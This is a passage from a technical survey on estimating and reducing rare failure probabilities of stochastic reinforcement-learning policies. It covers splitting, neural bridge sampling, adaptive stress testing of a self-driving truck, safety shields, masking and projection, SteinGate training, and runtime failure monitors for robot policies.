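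A good importance function can be hard to find when timing matters. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives one automatically from the model and accounts for when each pending event will happen. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali improve on this method in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). When the program copies a run, it can draw new times for pending events, given how long each has already been waiting. The importance function is then based on every time that is still possible, instead of the single one drawn earlier. They also stop runs that can no longer fail before the horizon. For example, a robot that moves at most 1 metre per decision cannot reach a staircase 30 metres away within 20 decisions. These changes made estimates substantially more accurate for models of equipment failure and a queueing network, none of which contained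 a neural policy.

Copies of a run are only useful if they later behave differently, so either the policy or the environment has to be random. In a deterministic simulator, a policy that always takes its most likely action would repeat the same run. A saved state must include everything needed to continue the run, such as the hidden state of a recurrent policy, but each copy needs new random numbers.

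A stochastic policy can have nearly the same problem. Suppose it takes its most likely action with probability 0.9999 and the simulator is deterministic. Two runs started from the same saved state, with ten decisions left, then have about a 99.8% chance of being identical, so a thousand runs started from 100 saved states provide little more information than 100 runs, one from each state.

Splitting also cannot help if a single improbable action takes the system straight from normal driving to a crash, because there is no intermediate level to reach. Importance sampling handles that case well, as the single-decision example shows. Splitting is better suited to failures that build up through many small deviations.

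### Gradual distributions instead of levels

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) combines ideas from both methods. It replaces the sharp levels with a series of distributions that increasingly favour dangerous runs as a parameter $\beta$ rises from zero. Let $f$ be a safety score and let failure mean $f\le\gamma$. Each distribution multiplies the original probability density of a safe run by $e^{-\beta(f-\gamma)}$ and leaves that of a failing run unchanged.

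The method estimates the ratio by which the total probability shrinks from each distribution to the next, then multiplies these ratios. Each estimate is accurate only if the neighbouring distributions overlap, so a neural network learns to reshape both into approximately the same standard form, which increases the overlap. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score to push runs towards danger, or an approximate gradient if the simulator does not provide one.

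Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows relative errors over ten trials, which are the square roots of the published mean squared errors. For the two racing agents, the published figures include only the variation between trials.

| Problem | Failure probability | Plain simulation | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
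|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mountain car | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | $2.3\times10^{-5}$ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing agent A (AttentionAgentRacer) | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent B (WorldModelRacer) | $9.5\times10^{-6}$ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Adaptive splitting did worse than plain simulation on the mountain car, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The car's failures form a thin, irregular region that is difficult to explore. A formal proof showed that the controller succeeds from a range of start positions with zero velocity. Adding a very small random start velocity, which the proof did not cover, produced the failures in the table.

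The racing agents show why rare failures need separate measurement. Their average rewards were almost the same, at 903 and 899, but agent A was about 2.6 times as likely to score below 150. Plain simulation with the same budget could not detect this difference.

### Searching for failures without estimating their probability

Falsification searches for failing runs without needing to weight them. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used an adversarial search to find catastrophic failures of trained agents. Xu and colleagues explain that such a search adjusts the environment at the start of each episode and does not account for the interactions that follow. It can therefore find a dangerous starting layout, but it does not control the noise or the actions sampled from the policy later in the run.

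Adaptive stress testing trains a second reinforcement-learning agent to disturb the system at every step until it fails, and rewards the agent for using likely disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of each disturbance's probability density as the reward. A run that ends without a collision is penalized, and the penalty grows with the smallest distance to the other vehicle. If the penalty is large enough, the agent's best strategy is the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a crash.

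If the policy chooses from a finite list of actions and the environment is deterministic, the probability of this one run is also a lower bound on the failure probability, though it can be far below the actual value. In the example with 20 decisions, each run with exactly one unsafe action has a probability of about 0.0001, but there are 20 such runs, so the failure probability is about 20 times higher. With continuous disturbances, a single run has a probability density, not a probability, so it gives no such bound.

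Warner and colleagues stress-tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front of it. They disturbed the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, using a noise model representing the largest error the specification allows. None of the 2,000 plain runs ended in a collision, while 94.6% of the 300 runs with the trained stress tester did. These collisions tended to follow a single pattern.

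A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly keeps the most dangerous 30% of noise sequences and trains a generative model to produce more like them. Only 3.1% of its runs ended in a collision, but the failures were more varied and involved noise that was far more likely to occur. Neither method's collision rate estimates the truck's failure probability. The 2,000 plain runs are still the best evidence for that, and they only show with 95% confidence that the probability is at most about 0.15% per run under the assumed noise.

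The collisions are still useful for improving the truck. Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine found by the diffusion method as physically unavoidable and five as planner failures. They also grouped 300 collisions from stress testing into three typical noise patterns, which reproduced the failures when applied again.

Like a learned proposal, a generative model can miss whole types of failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that cause collisions at a four-way intersection. In similar work, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent than others and soon dominated the training data. The model then missed failures involving vehicles from the other directions.

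## Reducing the risk and checking the changed policy

If the failure probability is too high, engineers can change how the software picks actions, add a component that overrides dangerous ones, or retrain the network. Each change produces a new policy with its own induced Markov chain and failure probability.

### What each change does to one decision

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead, and it makes one decision per second. It can brake hard (6 metres per second squared), brake gently (3 metres per second squared), coast or accelerate. Coasting does not cause a collision within the next second, but it leaves only 30 metres, and a hard stop from that speed takes 33. Coasting is therefore unsafe because it makes a crash unavoidable, and so does accelerating. After a second of gentle braking, the car has 31.5 metres left and needs 24 for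 a hard stop.

The original policy draws one of the two unsafe actions 5% of the time. The table shows how each change alters the probabilities.

| Change | Brake hard | Brake gently | Coast | Accelerate | What it requires |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.750 | 0.049 | 0.001 | |
| Take the most likely action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Only the network |
| Cut off probabilities below 1% and rescale | 0.200 | 0.751 | 0.049 | 0 | A threshold |
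| Mask unsafe actions | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | A safety check of every action |
| Replace an unsafe draw with a random safe action | 0.225 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 | A safety check of every action |
| Shield that replaces an unsafe draw with hard braking | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | A check of the drawn action and a safe fallback |
| Project an unsafe draw onto the nearest safe action | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | A safety check and a distance between actions |
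| Retrain until both unsafe logits fall by 5 | 0.210 | 0.789 | 0.00035 | 0.000007 | Training data or a simulator, and a penalty for danger |

Before the policy samples an action, masking removes the unsafe actions and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, here 0.95. Replacement and projection correct the action after the policy samples it. A runtime shield sits between the policy and the machine and overrides any action not shown to be safe.

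Most of these methods depend on the safety check. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) require the check to approve an action only if every state the action can lead to is safe and has at least one approved action. By induction, a system that starts in such a state never runs out of approved actions. The check therefore needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. If the disturbances are unbounded, an absolute guarantee is generally impossible.

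### Removing the randomness

Always taking the most likely action is the simplest change. It prevents the controller from randomly sampling an unlikely unsafe action. In Gross and Spieker's Crazy Climber test, it lowered the collision probability from 1 to 0. It also makes the controller's choices repeatable, which helps engineers investigate incidents. However, the resulting policy may not be optimal, even in a fully observable MDP, where some deterministic policy is optimal.

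A deterministic policy can also get stuck when the agent cannot tell two states apart. Suppose a robot is at one end of a smoke-filled corridor and has 20 decisions to reach an exit in the middle. It can move east or west. The right direction takes it out, and the wrong one runs it into a wall, where it stays. Both ends look the same in the smoke. A policy that goes east with probability 0.55 and west with probability 0.45 fails from the east end only if it draws *east* 20 times in a row:

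$$0.55^{20}\approx6.4\times10^{-6}$$

The policy that always takes the most likely action goes east every time. It escapes at once when it starts at the west end, but fails with probability 1 when it starts at the east end. Giving the robot a memory of hitting the wall would solve the problem, but that requires a different policy.

Removing randomness can also violate a constraint that only a mixture of actions satisfies. Suppose a truck can take a north road past a school or a south road past a hospital. Either road carries a crash risk of 10 in a million per trip, and the specification allows at most 6 in a million per trip at each place. A policy that goes north with probability 0.52 exposes the school to a risk of 5.2 in a million and the hospital to 4.8, so it meets both limits. The most-likely-action policy always goes north, which keeps the total risk at 10 in a million but puts all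 of it on the school, exceeding the limit there. A policy that alternated between the roads would meet both limits on average without randomness, but it would have to store which road the truck took last.

### Cutting off unlikely actions

Removing actions below a probability threshold keeps some of the policy's randomness, but the threshold doesn't depend on what the actions do. In the braking example, a 1% threshold removes *accelerate* but keeps *coast*, which is just as fatal and 49 times as likely.

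It can also remove an action that the system needs. Suppose a delivery robot stops on a level crossing because something blocks its way. Twenty times a second, the policy draws *wait* with probability 0.992 and *reverse* with probability 0.008, and a single *reverse* command is enough to clear the track. A train arrives in 60 seconds. The probability that the robot draws *wait* every time is

$$0.992^{1200}\approx6.5\times10^{-5}$$

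With a 1% threshold, the robot never reverses, and the train hits it every time. Here the deployed software and the analyst's model both drop the action, so the rescaled chain is the correct one to check, and checking it would give a failure probability of 1.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five training algorithms and trained each combination ten times. The safety check used a precomputed set of states from which a known controller can keep the system safe despite bounded disturbances. An action passed only if every possible next state was in this set.

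None of the protected policies violated the safety limits. The table shows average rewards over 30 test episodes with the quadrotor, where values closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of decisions in which the method changed the action.

| Training algorithm | Unprotected | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
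| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 (deterministic policy) | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms, but projection beat random replacement for continuous PPO, and masking did best for TD3. The masking result for continuous actions reflects a crude method that squeezes the whole range of actions into a safe box with the same centre, so it also changes actions that were already safe. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution, and moving actions to the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next decision.

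The unprotected continuous PPO and TD3 policies had violation rates of 0.94 and 0.95. The unprotected discrete PPO policy earned the best reward and had no violations in 30 episodes. That result rules out only failure probabilities above about 9.5% per episode, so it doesn't show that a safety layer is unnecessary. The evidence that the protected policies are safe is much stronger, because a proof covers every state and disturbance in the model.

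Penalising the agent whenever the safety layer intervened usually improved training. For continuous PPO with random replacement, the penalty cut interventions from 23% to 10% of decisions and raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. Without a penalty, a policy can learn to rely on the layer and keep proposing unsafe actions. If engineers later remove the layer, for example to save computing time, they would deploy a policy that never had to avoid unsafe actions on its own.

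The survey assumes that engineers already have a suitable model. Some later methods learn one, including two from 2026 discussed earlier, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *RECREG*. Engineers can then use shields on more systems, but statistical errors in the learned model also affect the shield, so its guarantee is no longer absolute.

### Policies that can only draw safe actions

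Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, build the safety limit into the policy's distribution, so that the probability of drawing an action outside the safe set is zero. Without this limit, if a policy's steering angles are normally distributed with a mean of 6 degrees to the left and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and anything beyond 8 degrees is unsafe, about 16% of its draws are unsafe.

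The simplest solution is to redraw until the action is safe. If $\varrho$ is the original density and $\mathbb{S}(s)$ the set of safe actions, the new density inside that set is

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\varrho(a|s)}{\int_{\mathbb{S}(s)}\varrho(b|s)\,db}$$

In the example, redrawing until an action is safe divides the density below 8 degrees by 0.84, the probability that a draw is safe. The policy needs about 1.2 draws on average, but it would need 100 if only 1% of draws were safe. In Gros and Zanon's setting, redrawing can be too slow because each check requires solving an optimization problem over the system's predicted future.

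Another option is a softmax over a planning cost $\Phi(a)$ with an added barrier that grows near the limit. With a single limit at distance $d(a)$, the density is proportional to

$$e^{-\Phi(a)}\,d(a)^{\tau}$$

where $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the barrier. Unlike an ordinary softmax, this density falls to zero at the limit and stays there beyond it. Drawing from it is expensive, because standard sampling methods have to evaluate the cost many times for each action.

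Gros and Zanon prefer to add a random term to the planning problem and solve it once per decision. In the steering example, the software draws $d$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and minimizes $\tfrac12(u-6)^2+d\,u$ subject to $u\le8$. The solution, $u=\min(6-d,\,8)$, is always safe but equals exactly 8 degrees in 16% of cases, as it would with projection.

This concentration at the limit leaves no safety margin. If the true limit is 7.9 degrees, the policy that redraws exceeds it in 1.5% of decisions and the planning policy in 17%. Gros and Zanon smooth the optimization with a barrier, mainly to compute the gradients needed for training, but the barrier also moves the solutions slightly inside the limit.

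The safe set is only as reliable as the data used to compute it. Their method requires the assumed range of disturbances to contain every observed disturbance, and they acknowledge that a finite data set leaves the probability of safety below 1. For example, if the range runs from the smallest to the largest of 1,000 independent measurements of a single disturbance, the next measurement falls outside it with probability $2/1{,}001$, or about 0.2%. Such a disturbance may not cause a failure, but the proof doesn't cover it.

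### Training against rare, costly episodes

Retraining can target rare failures directly instead of the average cost. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, compare the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. They divide each episode's cost by the permitted limit and cap the result at 1, so all episodes over the limit count equally. Let $q$ be the distribution of this cost $C$ under the current policy, $p$ the reference distribution, and $h$ a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the cost becomes dangerous. The certificate is

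$$\mathbb{E}_q[h(C)]\le\mathbb{E}_p[h(C)]+\lambda\,D(q,p)$$

$D$ is a Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a set of samples departs from a reference distribution without estimating the density the samples came from. SteinGate treats episodes with zero cost and episodes over the limit separately, and penalises only changes in the dangerous direction. If the right-hand side is within a risk budget, the next training step updates the policy to increase the reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost.

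The bound holds if $\lambda$ is at least 1 and at least a constant that depends on $h$ and $p$. Another theorem covers the policy after the next update, with high probability, if the update is small and $\lambda$ is large enough. The required $\lambda$ is inversely proportional to a lower confidence limit on the discrepancy, so no finite value is enough when that limit is zero.

The experiments did not meet these conditions. One part of the discrepancy had a weight of 0.10, where the proof needs at least 1. On two of the main tasks, each check used only 16 episodes. If the theorem's error parameter is 0.05, its allowance for sampling error is then at least

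$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/0.05)}{2\times16}}\approx0.77$$

This is enormous compared with the quantities being estimated, which are shares of episodes between 0 and 1.

The default settings may prevent the Stein test from approving any policy. The reference is a Beta(2, 5) distribution, and the risk budget is 0.10. If $h$ switches from 0 to 1 at half the cost limit, as the listed parameters suggest, the reference has a risk of about 0.11. The discrepancy can only add to that, so every policy would exceed the budget. Reward training would then depend on an exception in the algorithm. When practically no sampled episode exceeds the limit and the plain average of $h$ is no higher than the reference's, the algorithm uses that average instead.

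SteinGate nevertheless trained much safer policies than CPO, a standard method that limits the average cost. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes in the last fifth of training stayed within the cost limit, compared with 25.8% for CPO and 98.8% for EVO, which fits a statistical model to the highest-cost episodes. SteinGate's episodes within the limit earned an average return of 9.77, compared with 3.68 for EVO and 19.21 for CPO. On the other three navigation tasks, between 99.2% and 99.8% of SteinGate's episodes stayed within the limit. These results support using SteinGate for training, but its 1.3% violation rate on PointGoal1 is 13,000 times a limit of $10^{-6}$.

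### Predicting failures while the robot runs

Formal tools cannot handle the large generative policies that control some robots from camera images. These policies sample a whole sequence of future movements at a time. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) developed FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm when such a policy appears likely to fail. They tested it on policies trained by imitating demonstrations and left reinforcement learning to future work.

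FIPER calculates two scores. The first is the error of a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. This error grows when the robot's observations are unlike those in the successful runs. The second is the entropy of a batch of action sequences that the policy samples for the same observation, which is high when the sequences vary widely. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

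The results below are averages over five tasks. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum run length.

| Version | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both scores, simple time-varying thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores, constant conformal thresholds | 59% | 13% | 45% |
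| Either score, constant conformal thresholds | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from past examples, guarantees an upper limit on FIPER's false alarms in successful runs like those used for calibration. This guarantee does not cover the version that caught 91% of failures. No version has a guarantee on missed failures, because that would require examples of failures.

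*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also develops monitors that need no failure data. They check for inconsistent behaviour and lack of progress on the task. One of them, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive action predictions. In Römer and colleagues' tests, STAC had an accuracy of 68% and FIPER 78%, with successful and failed runs weighted equally.

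An entropy score is a poor way to detect a rare unsafe action from an otherwise confident policy. An unsafe action with a probability of 0.0001 has almost no effect on the true entropy and appears in only about 1% of 100-sample batches. A shield that checks the action the policy actually draws would catch it, if a reliable check exists.

Even a good monitor leaves some risk. Let $p$ be the policy's failure probability per run without the monitor, and $m$ the share of failures that the monitor misses or reports too late. After a timely alarm, a fallback such as an emergency stop fails with probability $r$. The monitor raises a false alarm in a fraction $f$ of the other runs, and the fallback then causes a failure with probability $r'$. The remaining failure probability is

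$$p\,\big[m+(1-m)\,r\big]+(1-p)\,f\,r'$$

With $p=1\%$, $m=9\%$, $r=5\%$, $f=35\%$ and $r'=0.1\%$, this is about 0.17%. A perfect fallback would still leave 0.09%.

Engineers therefore have to measure the miss rate, which takes many failures. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of failures, they need to test it on 299 failures and have it catch them all. If the policy fails once in a million runs, collecting that many by plain simulation takes about 300 million runs. It is faster to provoke failures, as Römer and colleagues did by changing the objects or their positions. However, the monitor may miss a different share of the failures in normal use.

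### Checking the changed policy

The original policy's verification result is of little use for the new policy unless the change is very small. If the change moves at most a fraction $\delta$ of the action probability in any state, the failure probability over $k$ decisions can rise or fall by at most $k\delta$, as with a simulator that differs slightly from the real machine. In the braking example, $\delta$ is at least 0.05 for every method that removes both unsafe actions, so the bound is useless after 20 decisions.

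For a system with finitely many states, a model checker can analyse the policy and the shield together. If the shield replaces every rejected action with a fallback $b$, and $u(s)$ is the probability that the policy proposes an action the shield rejects, the new transition probabilities are

$$P'(s,s')=\sum_{a\ \text{approved}}\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)+u(s)\,P(s'|s,b)$$

This formula assumes that the shield receives the true state, but a shield often relies on the same sensors as the policy. In the earlier pedestrian example, a shield that uses the same camera would let the vehicle keep driving whenever the camera misses the pedestrian. It could correct only the unsafe actions that the policy samples by chance when the camera does detect the pedestrian, and these cause a small part of the risk in that example. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a verified perception system whose errors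 stay within known bounds.

Engineers need to rerun the simulation tests with the shield switched on. They should also retrain any importance-sampling proposal, because one trained on the old policy may concentrate on failures that the shield now prevents and rarely produce the ones that remain. The tests also have to include the shield's computing time. If a safety check takes longer than the time allowed for a decision, the software has to act without the result, and that fallback action is part of the policy being tested.
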